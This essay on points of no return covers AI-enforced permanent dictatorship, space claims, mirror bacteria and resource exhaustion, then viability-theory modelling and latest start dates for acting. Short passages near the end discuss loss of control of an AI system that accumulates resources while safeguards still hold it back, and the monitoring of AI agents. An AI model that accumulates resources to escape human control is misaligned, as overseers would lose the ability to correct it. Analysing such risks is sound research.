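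Dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse, change sides or die. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any mental work a person can, might remove that need. In the essay on path dependence that gave the definition of lock-in, Forethought's MacAskill describes how a dominant power could make a constitution permanent. The power would train an AI to enforce the constitution and design every police and military robot to obey that AI. It would store copies of the AI in many places, so that no single attack could destroy them all, and periodically reload the original to check that later versions had kept the same goals. The rulers might also live indefinitely as software, or design new citizens who approve of them.

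A group might need much less control than this at the start. MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a process in which rulers who are secure for ten years use that time to secure another twenty, then use those twenty to secure forty, and so on.

Whether a regime can last indefinitely depends on how its chance of falling changes over time. Suppose the first period lasts ten years, each later period is twice as long as the one before, and the regime has a 10% chance of falling in each. It has a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or 10,230 years, but it will almost certainly fall eventually. If its preparations instead halve the risk each period, from 10% to 5%, then 2.5% and so on, it has an 81% chance of never falling. In both cases, most of the risk that matters to people alive at the start comes in the first few periods.

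A takeover can lead to permanent rule even if the technology needed to make it permanent doesn't exist yet. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives the example of a dictator who secures ten years in power, uses them to gain another twenty, and gets AGI during those twenty. The loss date could therefore be the date of an ordinary coup, up to thirty years before the rule becomes permanent.

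After such a coup, the people who could reverse it are the soldiers and officials the regime still needs, and foreign governments. Some of them would want to. Reversal gets harder as machines replace the soldiers and officials, so the best time to act is early in the first ten years. It would be easier still to prevent the coup, for example by making sure that no single company or country controls the most capable AI.

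There is plenty of evidence that rulers try to entrench themselves, but none that they can do so permanently. The crusade Pope Innocent III launched in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect, killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had vanished from Europe by 1350. In Cambodia, Pol Pot was telling his party to purify itself in 1978, but a Vietnamese invasion overthrew him in January 1979. AI might make permanent entrenchment possible, but nobody has observed an AI keep a fixed goal for even ten years.

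### The first claims on other star systems

Space settlement could permanently decide who owns nearly everything outside the Earth. MacAskill cites an estimate that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft, at close to the speed of light, to every star system in the Milky Way and to galaxies beyond it. Each would carry an AI and machines that could build an industry on arrival. If whoever reaches a star system first keeps it, the groups that are strongest when the launches begin will own most of these systems.

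Such claims would be permanent only if settled systems are much easier to defend than to attack. Forethought's 2026 essay gives reasons to think they would be. An attacker would have to cross an enormous distance and hit particular targets from light years away, while the defender could surround itself with clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. But every defensive advantage on Earth, from castles to trenches, ended when somebody invented a better way to attack. Nobody knows what weapons a civilisation would have once it had invented nearly everything it could.

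The speed of the first spacecraft affects how long others have to respond. If the first spacecraft travel at half the speed of light, a rival that launches ten years later at 99% of light speed overtakes them after about ten light years. If they travel at 99% and the rival follows ten years later at 99.9%, it catches up only after about 1,100 light years, and millions of stars lie closer than that. The loss date for those stars is then soon after the first launch, even though settlers may take centuries to reach them. It could be even earlier, when governments agree on who may launch.

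Owners would have little reason to give a star system back. The best way to keep the choice open is to delay it. Forethought suggests a temporary ban on acquiring resources in space, and reauthorisation clauses, under which a treaty lapses unless its members renew it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 already forbids countries to claim territory beyond the Earth, but a member can leave with a year's notice. A race would also favour whoever deliberated least, since a careful group could lose thousands of systems by spending a few years in debate. This candidate has the weakest evidence of the five, because it relies on physics that permits the journey and on guesses about everything afterwards. A permanent allocation might also be better than endless war if the owners were many and decent.

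### An organism that nobody can recall

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and life on Earth uses mostly one. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, the biologist Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists, some of whom had worked towards mirror cells, warned in *Science* against making one. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might have little defence against a mirror bacterium. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not affect it either.

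Once such an organism had spread through soil and water, nearly everybody would want to remove it, but the obstacle would be physical. The work of removing it would grow very quickly. If a population spreads outward by one kilometre a week, it covers about 50 square kilometres after four weeks and about 8,500 after a year. In 1859 a landowner released two dozen rabbits in Australia. Their descendants spread across most of the continent within about fifty years, and Australians have never got rid of them. The eradication of smallpox in the 1970s is a hopeful precedent, but health workers had a vaccine, and the virus did not persist in animals.

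The loss date would be the day of release, or a few weeks later if people noticed the release at once. Widespread deaths might follow months or years afterwards. Never building the organism is by far the best option, because people can destroy a laboratory culture only if they know about it and nothing has leaked. Mirror versions of single molecules are useful in medicine, since the body breaks them down slowly, and they can't reproduce. But research that assembles more of the parts of a mirror cell makes a complete one easier to build, and scientists disagree about where to stop. Adamala and her colleagues thought a complete cell was at least ten years away, so there is time to reach an agreement.

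Experiments support parts of the argument, showing for instance that mirror proteins resist digestion and provoke weak immune responses. Estimates of how well a whole mirror bacterium would survive outside a laboratory are extrapolations, and nobody can safely test them in the open. This is still the clearest of the five cases, because a few laboratories could take the step alone and nobody has a tested way to undo it.

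### A collapse after the easy fuel is gone

The astronomer Fred Hoyle argued in 1964 that the climb to high technology is "a one-shot affair" on each planet. The first technological civilisation uses up the coal, the oil and the rich metal ores near the surface. If it then collapses, its successors can't reach what is left without the machines that those fuels made possible.

This loss happens only if easy coal runs out and there is a collapse, in either order. The coal running out might pass without notice, because nobody would be worse off until a later collapse, perhaps centuries afterwards. Suppose the chance of a collapse is 2%, and running out of easy coal lowers the chance of recovery from 90% to 60%. Running out then adds 0.6 percentage points to existential risk. That increase matters, but by itself it is far below any reasonable loss threshold.

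Later work has mostly weakened Hoyle's argument. Ord points out in *The Precipice* that people built civilisations independently at least seven times, and that survivors would find smelted metal in the ruins of cities. Lewis Dartnell, who has written about how survivors could rebuild, thinks an industrial revolution without coal would be difficult but possible, using charcoal, water power and wind. Brazil still makes part of its iron with charcoal. A new start would also need far less coal than the world now burns. Britain mined about 290 million tonnes in 1913, its record year, while the world now mines more than eight billion tonnes a year, nearly thirty times as much.

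Recovery would be up to the survivors, who would certainly want it, so earlier generations can help through what they leave behind. The cheapest help is to leave some shallow coal in the ground and to keep books and seeds in places likely to survive. Hoyle's claim about other species depends on the timescale. Much of the world's coal is about 300 million years old, and the Earth should stay habitable for at least another 500 million, so a species that evolved long after humans might find new deposits. The evidence on recovery is better than the evidence on space settlement because societies have rebuilt before, but none of them had fallen from an industrial economy.

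### How much might be settled this century

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century, and his estimate covers steps like these. Variance measures how widely the possible values are spread. If the future will be worth either 0 or 1, with even chances, a fall of a third is like learning by 2100 that the chance of the good outcome has moved from 50% to either 79% or 21%. Most of the uncertainty would remain, but people would know which outcome was more likely.

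The estimate rests on several judgements, starting with the view that AGI will probably arrive this century. In August 2025, MacAskill cited forecasts from the site Metaculus that put the chance of AGI at 77% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. MacAskill also thinks it more likely than not that AGI will bring explosive growth in technology and industry. Even a small lead could then become decisive, so a single country or alliance would probably come to dominate. Its leaders would want to protect themselves from the upheaval, they might live indefinitely, and space settlement could follow soon. The one-third estimate isn't calculated from these judgements. If any of the early ones is wrong, for instance because progress after AGI is gradual, the figure should be much lower. It also includes changes for the better, so it isn't an estimate of how likely a loss is.

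### The objection that effects wash out

Many people who think about the very long term doubt that anything short of extinction has lasting effects. Empires, religions and dictatorships have come and gone, and knowing about any one of them should not help anyone predict whether the world will be better or worse millions of years later. If they are right, four of the five candidates matter far less than they seem to, and the release of an organism matters mainly if it kills everyone.

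Forethought replies that the objection would also remove any long-term reason to prevent an AI from disempowering humanity. Such an AI would probably build its own civilisation, which the objection implies would turn out as well as ours in the long run. Most people who worry about the distant future do want to prevent such a takeover, so they already accept that one event this century could make a civilisation predictably worse.

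A more direct reply is that the causes of past change may not last. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes these causes in *Weak point in "most important century"*. Emperors died and their heirs had other ideas, and governments could not see or control most of what happened. Droughts and plagues disrupted government plans, and elected leaders kept trying to improve things. Advanced technology could weaken all of these causes. A society of digital people could keep copies of anything important and restore them whenever something changed.

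Karnofsky adds that lock-in becomes more likely over time, because a society has to keep avoiding it but may need only a few years to bring it about. If the chance of a society choosing lock-in were 1% in each decade, the chance that it would do so within a thousand years would be 63%. This assumes that the chance per decade never falls, though a society that valued its openness might learn to protect it. Karnofsky is far from confident in the argument and calls it one of the less developed parts of a series on why this century may be the most important.

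### Hanson's criticism and the role of competition

The economist Robin Hanson made a different objection in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his 2022 review of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. Hanson thinks the book mixes up two processes: an immortal power with fixed values taking over the world, and long competition that leaves only the values that compete best, without anyone taking over. People could act against a takeover at a particular time, but there might be no such time to act against competition.

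Hanson thinks immortality does not produce fixed values. Companies, cities and nations can last for centuries, but their values change. Software doesn't age, but programs that people keep modifying decay until someone has to replace them. A takeover would also require one AI to get far ahead of all others, which he considers unlikely. He expects that even a power that ruled the Earth would face competition from aliens in about a billion years.

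MacAskill's later essay partly answers this. An AI could check its successors against a stored original, which no company or city can do, but it would have to do so without a serious error for a very long time. The essay assumes growth fast enough to turn a small lead into a decisive one, though not that a single AI leaps ahead overnight, and Hanson's doubt applies to that assumption too. The point about aliens matters least, because aliens arriving in a billion years would be too late to help anyone living under a dictatorship here.

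Competition on Earth is a more serious obstacle to lock-in. Karnofsky considers it the source of change that technology is least likely to remove, because a government with complete control at home can still face an attack from abroad. Competition could end if the first country to automate science gained the equivalent of centuries of progress in a few months, if the major powers divided up the galaxy and promised to leave one another alone, or if settlements in space were too hard to attack.

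Ongoing competition may still have a predictable result. If every society has to match its hardest-working and most aggressive rivals, the galaxy could fill with beings that do little except gather resources, whoever wins. No single step would be decisive, and the loss date would be the last time the competitors could have agreed on limits. A commenter on *Multilateral lock-in*, an essay about this possibility, doubted that such a contest would be stable enough, since European countries fought one another for centuries and most now cooperate in the European Union. This is a good reason not to assume that rivalry lasts forever, but those countries changed course only after two world wars and with a common enemy to the east. Rivals light years apart might never have a comparable reason to make peace.

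Agreeing on limits would probably need a body strong enough to enforce them, and Hanson fears such a body more than the problem it would solve. MacAskill's book proposes restraining competition while people work out which values are best. Hanson answers that a central power able to do that could fix its own values in place, and that the book never considers this risk. Forethought's 2026 essay does consider it, using an invented case in which a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioweapons this century from 1% to zero but make the future 5% less valuable for as long as it lasted. The expected value of the future is 99% of what it could be without the government and 95% with it, so people who care only about preventing extinction would choose the worse option. If the risk of extinction were 10%, the government would be the better choice. In either case, its founders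 would have to decide in advance who could dissolve it, and a reauthorisation clause would at least require its supporters to win the argument for keeping it every few years.

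## Computing the boundary in a model

The five questions about reversibility lead to a judgement that people can dispute. With an exact description of a system, a computer can calculate its points of no return. The method comes from viability theory, which the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin and his collaborators developed to study how to keep a changing system within limits. Researchers have applied it to fisheries, forests and the climate.

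The calculation has three inputs:

- the states that the system can be in, such as every possible number of fish in a lake
- the actions available in each state, and the state that each action leads to
- the acceptable states, such as those with at least a thousand fish.

The available actions are the intervention set, and the bad outcome is leaving the acceptable states.

The viability kernel is the set of states from which some course of action keeps the system within acceptable limits forever. The capture basin of a target is the set of states from which some course of action reaches the target. A lake with only 800 fish is outside the viability kernel, because its population is already below the acceptable limit. It may still be in the capture basin of the acceptable states, since the fish could recover if people stopped catching them.

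In *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms*, Kittel, Müller-Hansen and colleagues (2017) define both sets for a system whose state x changes at a rate f(x, u), where u is the action that people choose. If Y is the set of acceptable states, Z is the target and x₀ is the state at the start, the definitions are:

Viab(Y) = { x₀ in Y : some course of action keeps x(t) in Y for all t ≥ 0 }

Capt(Z) = { x₀ : some course of action brings x(t) into Z at some t ≥ 0 }

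Every course of action starting outside the viability kernel eventually leads to an unacceptable state. *Viability of Future Actions*, a 2025 machine learning paper, adds that a system that has left the kernel can return only by passing through an unacceptable state.

### A car that is still on safe ground

A car is d metres from the edge of a cliff and is moving towards it at v metres per turn. At the start of each turn, the driver can cut v by 1 or leave it unchanged, and the car then moves v metres. A state is acceptable if d is at least 0, so the car may stop exactly at the edge.

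If the driver brakes every turn from a speed of 5, the car moves 4 metres, then 3, 2 and 1, or 10 metres in total. From any speed v, the total is (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1, or v(v − 1)/2. The viability kernel therefore contains the states in which d is at least v(v − 1)/2.

Suppose v is 5 and d is 9. After one turn of braking, the car has a speed of 4 and is 5 metres from the edge. After two turns, it has a speed of 3 and is 2 metres away. After three, it is at the edge with a speed of 2, and on the fourth turn it goes over. The driver could no longer save the car at 9 metres, even though it stayed on safe ground for three more turns.

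With brakes that can cut v by 2 each turn, the car would move 3 metres and then 1, so it would need only 4 metres to stop. The state that was hopeless with the weaker brakes would leave 5 metres to spare, so the car could start braking later and still stop in time.

The capture basin, the set of states from which the driver can reach a target without going over the edge, depends on the target. If the target is to park anywhere on safe ground, the capture basin is the same as the viability kernel, because a car that never stops eventually runs out of ground. If the target is a charging point at the edge, a car parked 8 metres away is in the kernel but not in the capture basin, because this driver cannot speed up.

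### Finding the boundary by elimination

Few systems have a formula as simple as the car's, but a computer can find the viability kernel without one:

1. Start with all the acceptable states.
2. Delete each state from which every action leads straight to an unacceptable state.
3. Delete each state from which every action leads to an unacceptable or deleted state.
4. Repeat step 3 until there is nothing left to delete.

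If K₀ is the set of acceptable states and Kₙ is what remains after n rounds, each round applies the same rule:

Kₙ₊₁ = { x in Kₙ : some action leads from x to a state in Kₙ }

For speeds from 0 to 5 and distances from 0 to 10 metres, the car has 66 acceptable states. The first round deletes ten of them, including a speed of 5 at 3 metres, because the car would still move 4 metres while braking. The second round deletes six more, including a speed of 5 at 6 metres, because braking leads to a speed of 4 at 2 metres, which the first round deleted. The third round deletes three states, and the fourth deletes one, a speed of 5 at 9 metres. The fifth deletes none, so the remaining 46 states are the kernel.

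The table gives the shortest distance, in metres, that remains at each speed. At speeds of 0 and 1, the car can always stop in time.

| Speed | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | After round 4 | Final result with stronger brakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 4 |

A car starting from a state deleted in round n goes over on turn n if the driver brakes as hard as possible. The elimination therefore shows how long the event can be delayed once it can no longer be prevented, which is at most four turns for the car at 9 metres. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) explains that when the number of states is finite, the process ends after at most as many rounds as there are states.

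To find a capture basin, the computer starts with the target and works outward. It adds every state from which some action leads into the target, then every state from which some action leads to one of those, and continues until there are no more to add.

### Shelters, lakes, trenches and sunny abysses

Viability theory treats all actions alike, including doing nothing. In *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states*, Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues (2016) separate the default, which is what happens if nobody intervenes, from the ways people can manage the system. They call acceptable states sunny and unacceptable ones dark, and sort all states into regions. Four of these matter most for points of no return:

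- In a shelter, the system stays acceptable forever without any management. A parked car is in a shelter.
- In a lake, people can keep the system acceptable forever by managing it, or they can bring it to a shelter, but the way to the shelter passes through unacceptable states.
- In a trench, no course of action ever leads back to an acceptable state. The car is in a trench once it has gone over the cliff.
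- In a sunny abyss, the system is acceptable now but will sooner or later become unacceptable for good, whatever anyone does. The car at 9 metres is in a sunny abyss.

A society in a sunny abyss has passed its loss date but has not yet reached its event date. Life there may be pleasant, and people who look only at present conditions have no reason to worry.

A system can leave the viability kernel without entering an abyss. Suppose a country is certain to have a famine next year but can recover afterwards. The country is outside the kernel because it can't avoid an unacceptable state, but the loss is not permanent. Greaves's preferred definition of existential catastrophe requires a permanent loss, so the relevant boundary is the edge of the abysses and trenches. Using the edge of the kernel would date the loss too early.

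In some lakes, people must soon decide whether to accept a bad period on the way to lasting safety or to stay comfortable and depend on management forever. Kittel and colleagues illustrate this with ducklings that are falling down a waterfall that splits in two and have only a moment to choose a stream.

### A climate model with a deadline

Kittel and colleagues looked for these regions in a small model of the climate and the world economy. It has three variables. A is the carbon in the atmosphere above the pre-industrial level, in billions of tonnes. Y is the world's yearly economic output. S is the world's knowledge of renewable energy, measured by how much of this energy people have produced in the past, minus what they have forgotten. The variables change each year as follows:

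dA/dt = E − A/50

dY/dt = (0.03 − 0.0000857 × A) × Y

dS/dt = R − S/50

E is carbon emissions and R is renewable energy production. Oceans, plants and soil absorb a fiftieth of the extra carbon each year, and people forget a fiftieth of what they know. The economy grows by 3% a year minus the damage from warming, and this damage stops growth when A reaches 350. Energy use is proportional to output, and fossil fuels supply a share of 1/(1 + (S/σ)²), where σ is the level of knowledge at which renewable energy becomes as cheap as fossil fuel.

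A state is acceptable if A is at most 345, which corresponds to 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and output is at least $40 trillion a year, its level in 2000. The simulation starts from conditions in about 2015, with A at 240 and output at $70 trillion a year. Emissions are then about 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year and absorption is 4.8 billion, so A would reach the limit in roughly twenty years.

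People can use two policies. The low-growth policy halves the basic growth rate to 1.5%. The energy-transition policy taxes fossil fuels or subsidises renewables until the cost of renewable energy relative to fossil fuel has halved.

The energy-transition policy works by making knowledge about renewables grow instead of shrink. At the start, renewables supply 1.5% of energy, or about 7 billion gigajoules a year. People learn from producing this energy, but each year they forget the equivalent of 10 billion gigajoules, so without the policy knowledge shrinks and the world stays on fossil fuels. The policy doubles production to about 14 billion gigajoules a year, so knowledge grows, renewables get cheaper and people use more of them. Eventually fossil fuels disappear without further policy, and the world is in a shelter.

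But carbon passes the limit before this happens, even if people use both policies. The alternative is to hold growth down. A permanent basic rate of 1.5% would leave the world too poor, with an output of $24 trillion, but at 2.7% the economy settles at about $44 trillion and A at 315, both within the limits. The world would then depend on fossil fuels and have to restrain growth forever. The starting point in the model is therefore a lake, and people have a limited time to choose between exceeding the carbon limit for a while and managing growth permanently.

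This result is about the model, not the real world. The researchers deliberately chose a low figure for existing knowledge of renewables and guessed the rate of forgetting. Their result also depends on how finely the computer divides up the possible states. They cite another analysis of the same model, which used machine learning and found a path to the shelter that never exceeds the limits, so if that analysis is correct, there is no dilemma.

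The model is more useful for showing how abruptly a boundary can move. If the low-growth policy weakens slightly, the region in which people can rely on it forever shrinks. Once the policy can no longer bring basic growth below about 2.95% a year, the region vanishes. A government that gives up a little of its power to act might therefore lose this option entirely.

### Counting the options that remain

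A state is in the viability kernel if at least one course of action works, so the kernel does not show how many do. In "Lost options commitment", Martínez Montero, Brede and colleagues (2024) count them using a measure of the same name, which is the share of a fixed list of long-term plans that would no longer meet a chosen target.

In their example, the target is to keep the sea from rising more than 3 metres above its pre-industrial level at any time in the next 2,000 years. They combined three choices into 45 plans:

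- Countries cut carbon emissions slowly, at a medium pace or fast. Each year's emissions are lower than the last by 0.08, 0.25 or 0.75 billion tonnes. From 10 billion tonnes a year, reaching zero would take 125, 40 or 13 years.
- They remove no carbon dioxide from the air, or enough to take out 1 or 2 billion tonnes of carbon a year.
- They do nothing to block sunlight, or they reflect some of it by spraying sulphur dioxide into the upper atmosphere, containing up to 20 or 40 million tonnes of sulphur a year. They stop when emissions reach zero, or they continue for the full 2,000 years.

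The researchers took the state of the climate at ten-year intervals along several standard emissions scenarios. From each state, they simulated all 45 plans with a simple model of carbon, temperature and sea level, and counted how many failed.

Nine of the plans use neither carbon removal nor long-term spraying. In SSP2-4.5, a scenario with moderate emissions, three of these nine fail even if started in 2020, because emissions fall too slowly. Six fail if started in 2030, and all nine fail if started in 2050, even with the fastest cuts. Most of the 45 plans still work if started in 2050, but all of these commit later generations to removing carbon, spraying for two millennia, or both.

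The percentage depends heavily on which plans people could carry out. The nine lost plans are 20% of the 45. Eighteen of the 45 involve long-term spraying, and it is hard to believe any institution could keep this up for 2,000 years. Without those eighteen, the nine lost plans are a third of the remaining 27. If large-scale carbon removal also proves impossible, only the nine lost plans are left, and the percentage rises to 100%. Martínez Montero and colleagues count every plan equally and suggest that others could weight them by cost, risk or feasibility.

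Two states with the same temperature can leave very different numbers of options. The world is about equally warm in 2030 under a high-emissions scenario and in 2040 under a low one, but more plans fail in the first case, partly because emissions are higher and take longer to stop. A government that watches only the temperature could miss the boundary, because it also depends on emissions.

Lost options can also come back. In the low-emissions scenario, SSP1-2.6, countries begin to remove carbon from the air in about 2075, and by 2090 all 45 plans work again. A rise in the measure is therefore a warning, but the loss may not be permanent.

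Because ice melts slowly, more plans fail in longer simulations, up to about 2,500 years, after which the number of failures levels off. The warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide is uncertain, probably between 2 and 5 °C, and this uncertainty changes the number of failures about as much as choosing a different sea-level limit or simulation length does. In all these cases, most of the sea-level rise comes long after the decisions. Simulated sea levels differ little by 2100, so people could pass the loss date and see almost no effect for generations.

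### Which decisions matter most

Botta, Brede and colleagues (2023), in *Responsibility Under Uncertainty*, measure how much depends on a single decision. They compare the best choice now with the worst one, and assume in both cases that people make the best choices afterwards:

importance = (v − v′)/v

Here v is the expected value after the best choice now, and v′ is the expected value after the worst. The importance is 0 if both choices lead to equally good futures, and 1 if the worst choice destroys all the value that people could still achieve.

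In the example, humanity decides every ten years whether to start a transition to clean energy. The model has eight possible states, which combine whether the transition has started, whether the world is rich or poor, and whether severe climate damage is already unavoidable. Each decade earns one point if it ends with a rich world that can still avoid severe damage. Humanity succeeds in carrying out its choice 90% of the time.

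Over a single decade, delaying earns more than starting, an expected 0.468 points compared with 0.292, because the transition lowers the payoff in that decade. Starting is better over three decades or more. Over seven decades, the best plan is worth about 2.02 points, while delaying once and then acting as well as possible is worth about 1.67, so the importance of the decision is (2.02 − 1.67)/2.02, or about 0.17.

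If the world is still rich and undamaged ten years later but has not started the transition, the importance of the next decision is 0.567. Delay is more dangerous by then because the researchers assume that the chance of making severe damage unavoidable rises from 30% in the first decade without a transition to 70% in later ones. The present generation still cannot relax, because if it delays, the next generation has at most a 47% chance of being in such a good position.

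A decision can also become more important when it is harder to carry out. If a decision to start the transition always succeeds, its importance in the first decade is 0.155. This rises to 0.195 if the decision succeeds only half the time, probably because later attempts may fail too, which makes a lost decade harder to recover. The researchers chose all these probabilities for illustration, so the pattern is more informative than the numbers.

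The parliament has until the end of 2035 to pass a law against a world dictatorship. On the last day, passing the law makes the future worth 0.6, and failing to pass it makes it worth 0.2. The formula therefore gives the vote an importance of (0.6 − 0.2)/0.6, or 67%. A year earlier, the importance is 0, because a parliament that makes the best choices can still pass the law later. A search for loss dates can use this jump in importance to find the point of no return.

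But if the next parliament has only a 10% chance of passing the law, waiting lowers the expected value to 0.24, and the earlier vote has an importance of 60%. Assuming everyone will act well later makes nearly every decision before the last one look unimportant. Botta and colleagues recognise this and suggest using a more realistic forecast of later choices when there is reason to expect bad ones.

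### Where the calculation breaks down

A computer usually finds a viability kernel by dividing each variable into small steps and checking every combination. With 100 steps per variable, three variables give a million combinations, but ten give 100 billion billion, far too many to check. Kittel and colleagues say that larger models would need better algorithms.

Coarser steps make the problem manageable but can hide the boundary. If a computer records the car's distance only to the nearest 5 metres, it enters 9 metres as 10 and wrongly counts the car as safe. The standard algorithm that Kittel and colleagues use generally errs this way, so its kernel is too large. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) presents a method that always errs on the side of caution, which is much better for setting a deadline.

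In *Survivability of Deterministic Dynamical Systems*, Hellmann, Schultz and colleagues (2015) use random sampling instead of a grid of states. They start a simulation from many random states and count how many stay acceptable until a given time. If 700 out of 1,000 do, the true share is close to 70%, with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, however many variables the model has. They used this method on models of power grids, which are far too large for a grid of states. However, it estimates the size of the safe region but doesn't locate its edge, and it leaves out the choices that people could make along the way.

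Uncertain rules cause a different problem. Suppose the car's brakes have a one in ten chance of failing to grip on each turn. To stop from a speed of 5 within 10 metres, they have to grip five times in a row, which has a probability of 59%. Every moving car has some chance of going over the edge, however far away it is, so if the kernel includes only cars that are certain to be safe, it contains only parked cars. A useful answer requires someone to choose an acceptable probability, such as a 95% chance of stopping, and the boundary moves with that choice.

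The car example also assumes a single driver. Suppose there are two, each with a brake pedal that cuts the speed by 1 per turn. If both brake from a speed of 5, they need 4 metres to stop. If one does nothing, the other needs 10. If one presses an accelerator that adds 1 per turn, the other can never stop the car. Whether it is too late at 6 metres then depends on what the second driver wants. Methods exist for calculating what one player can guarantee against an opponent, but most political situations are a changing mixture of cooperation and rivalry.

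Even people who share a goal may act one after another. *A Thought Experiment on Sustainable Management of the Earth System* (Heitzig, Barfuss and Donges, 2018) describes generations that choose in turn between two paths for humanity. Suppose one path requires a sacrifice from the generation that takes it but is safe from then on. The other carries a 10% risk of permanent collapse and otherwise leaves the next generation with the same choice. Every generation could choose safety, so a model with one controller would find no point of no return before the collapse. But if every generation prefers to leave the sacrifice to the next, the chance of avoiding collapse for seven generations is only 48%.

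### What a model of politics or AI would need

A model of AI risk would need variables for how capable AI systems are, how much of the world's computing power governments can monitor, and how much the economy depends on AI. It would also need rules for how these variables change, including how companies, voters and rival governments respond to one another, though nobody has measured most of those responses.

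Researchers have made some progress on models with several decision-makers. *Quantifying Responsibility with Probabilistic Causation* (2021) treats the European Union and the United States as one player and China as another, and calculates how responsible each would be for climate outcomes in 2040. An earlier paper, *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games* (2020), also separates risks with known probabilities from risks to which nobody can assign a probability. A model of AI politics would need this distinction because most of its uncertainties are of the second kind. But neither paper computes a boundary, and two players are very few for modelling a contest between several companies and governments.

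Such a model would also need a time limit. A state belongs to a capture basin if the system can eventually reach the target from it, even if this takes a thousand years. In the model of human skill by Park and colleagues, people who gave up AI would always relearn what they had forgotten, so strictly speaking there is no point of no return. But relearning could take centuries, so anyone who needs those skills within a generation should treat them as lost.

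Existing work on AI either covers much smaller systems or describes the boundary in words. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) uses viability theory to monitor a single AI agent and estimates the time until the agent's behaviour leaves acceptable limits, which is a forecast of the event date. For the car at 9 metres, this method would give four turns' warning, although the driver already had no useful actions left. A monitor for points of no return would have to estimate the time until the system leaves the viability kernel, which requires knowing what people could still do to stop it.

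*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes something close to a sunny abyss, which it calls "suspended" loss of control. People will lose control of an AI system but have not lost it yet, for instance because the system is still accumulating resources. The description has no equations, so it can't be used to calculate whether a real system is in this situation. It also seems to cover cases in which safeguards are holding the system back for now. If people could keep those safeguards working indefinitely, the situation would still be inside the viability kernel.

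Sienicki and Sienicki use equations for probabilities instead of states. They multiply the chance of an AI catastrophe by the chance that it would become permanent, then add the chance of a permanent loss that does not begin with a catastrophe. They warn against measuring danger by the chance of permanence alone. For example, if the chance of a catastrophe is 20% and a quarter of catastrophes would be permanent, the risk of a permanent loss by this route is 5%. A safety measure that prevents most of the recoverable catastrophes and a few of the permanent ones might lower the chance of a catastrophe to 8%, with half of catastrophes being permanent. A catastrophe would then be twice as likely to be permanent, but the risk of a permanent loss by this route would have fallen to 4%.

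They also hold that no score can establish that a threshold has been crossed unless somebody has calibrated it against real outcomes. This standard is hard to meet for an event that must never happen even once. Modellers could at least calibrate the parts that recur, such as how quickly companies adopt a new AI system or how long governments take to respond to an accident. They could then recompute the boundary with many plausible values for the rest. If the present state is inside the kernel for nearly all of those values, there is probably still time. If it is inside for only half of them, modellers can compare the two halves to see which quantities are most worth measuring.

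## Turning the boundary into a latest start date

If a treaty takes four years to negotiate, people who need it in place by 2035 have to begin by 2031. The four years are its lead time, the time between deciding on an action and its taking effect. The date of crossing is the last day on which the remedy would still work if it were already in place. The latest start date follows by subtraction:

latest start date = date of crossing − lead time

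Nobody knows exactly when the crossing will come, so the latest start date also depends on how much risk of being late people will accept. Suppose the crossing is equally likely to come at any time from the start of 2030 to the start of 2040, and the remedy takes four years. A planner who subtracts four years from the average date, 2035, starts in 2031 and has an even chance of being late. A planner who accepts only a 10% chance of being late needs the remedy in place by 2031, one year into the ten-year range, and so has to start in 2027.

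Even a 10% chance of being late may be too high. In this example, each year of waiting after 2026 adds ten percentage points to that chance, so waiting another year makes sense only if it saves at least a tenth of what people would lose by being late. Delaying a cheap precaution against an enormous loss never saves that much, so the planner should start by 2026, while there is still no risk of being late.

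Averages are just as misleading for lead times. Suppose the remedy is equally likely to take two years, if its opponents give way, or eight, if they fight. A planner who relies on the five-year average would start in 2026. If the opponents then fight, the remedy will not be ready until 2034, and there is a 40% chance that the crossing will come first. The overall chance of being late is therefore 20%. To reduce it to 10%, the planner has to start in 2024.

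People who have missed their latest start date should not necessarily give up. If the remedy takes four years and they begin in 2029, they still have a 70% chance of finishing in time. They can also look for a faster remedy or a way to delay the crossing.

### A latest start date for the climate

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *The point of no return for climate action* (Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues, 2018). It gives the latest year in which governments can start cutting emissions and still have a 67% chance of keeping global warming below 2 °C in 2100. That year, which the paper calls the point of no return, is a latest start date, because the cuts would take decades.

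Their model converts carbon emissions into a concentration of carbon dioxide and then into a global average temperature. They derived it from CMIP5, a large collection of simulations by the world's main climate models, and included random variation, so each path of emissions leads to a range of possible temperatures. From this range they calculated that emissions from 2015 onwards can total at most 424 billion tonnes of carbon for a 67% chance of success.

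If the share of renewable energy rises by 2% a year once governments act, the latest start date is 2035. At 5% a year, it is 2045.

A much rougher calculation gives similar dates. Suppose renewables supply 15% of the world's energy and their share rises by two percentage points a year. Replacing the other 85% then takes 42.5 years. If emissions start at 11 billion tonnes of carbon a year and fall in a straight line to zero, people emit about 234 billion tonnes during the transition. That leaves 190 billion tonnes for the years before it, or about 17 years of emissions, so the transition has to begin by 2032. At five points a year, the transition takes 17 years and emits about 94 billion tonnes, so it can begin as late as 2045.

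The date depends heavily on how much risk governments accept. If they accept only a 5% chance of failure instead of 33%, the latest start date for the slower transition moves from 2035 to 2022. Removing large amounts of carbon from the air late in the century would delay it from 2035 to 2042. For a limit of 1.5 °C, Aengenheyster and colleagues found that it was already too late to start the slower transition without carbon removal, and that the latest start date with carbon removal was 2026.

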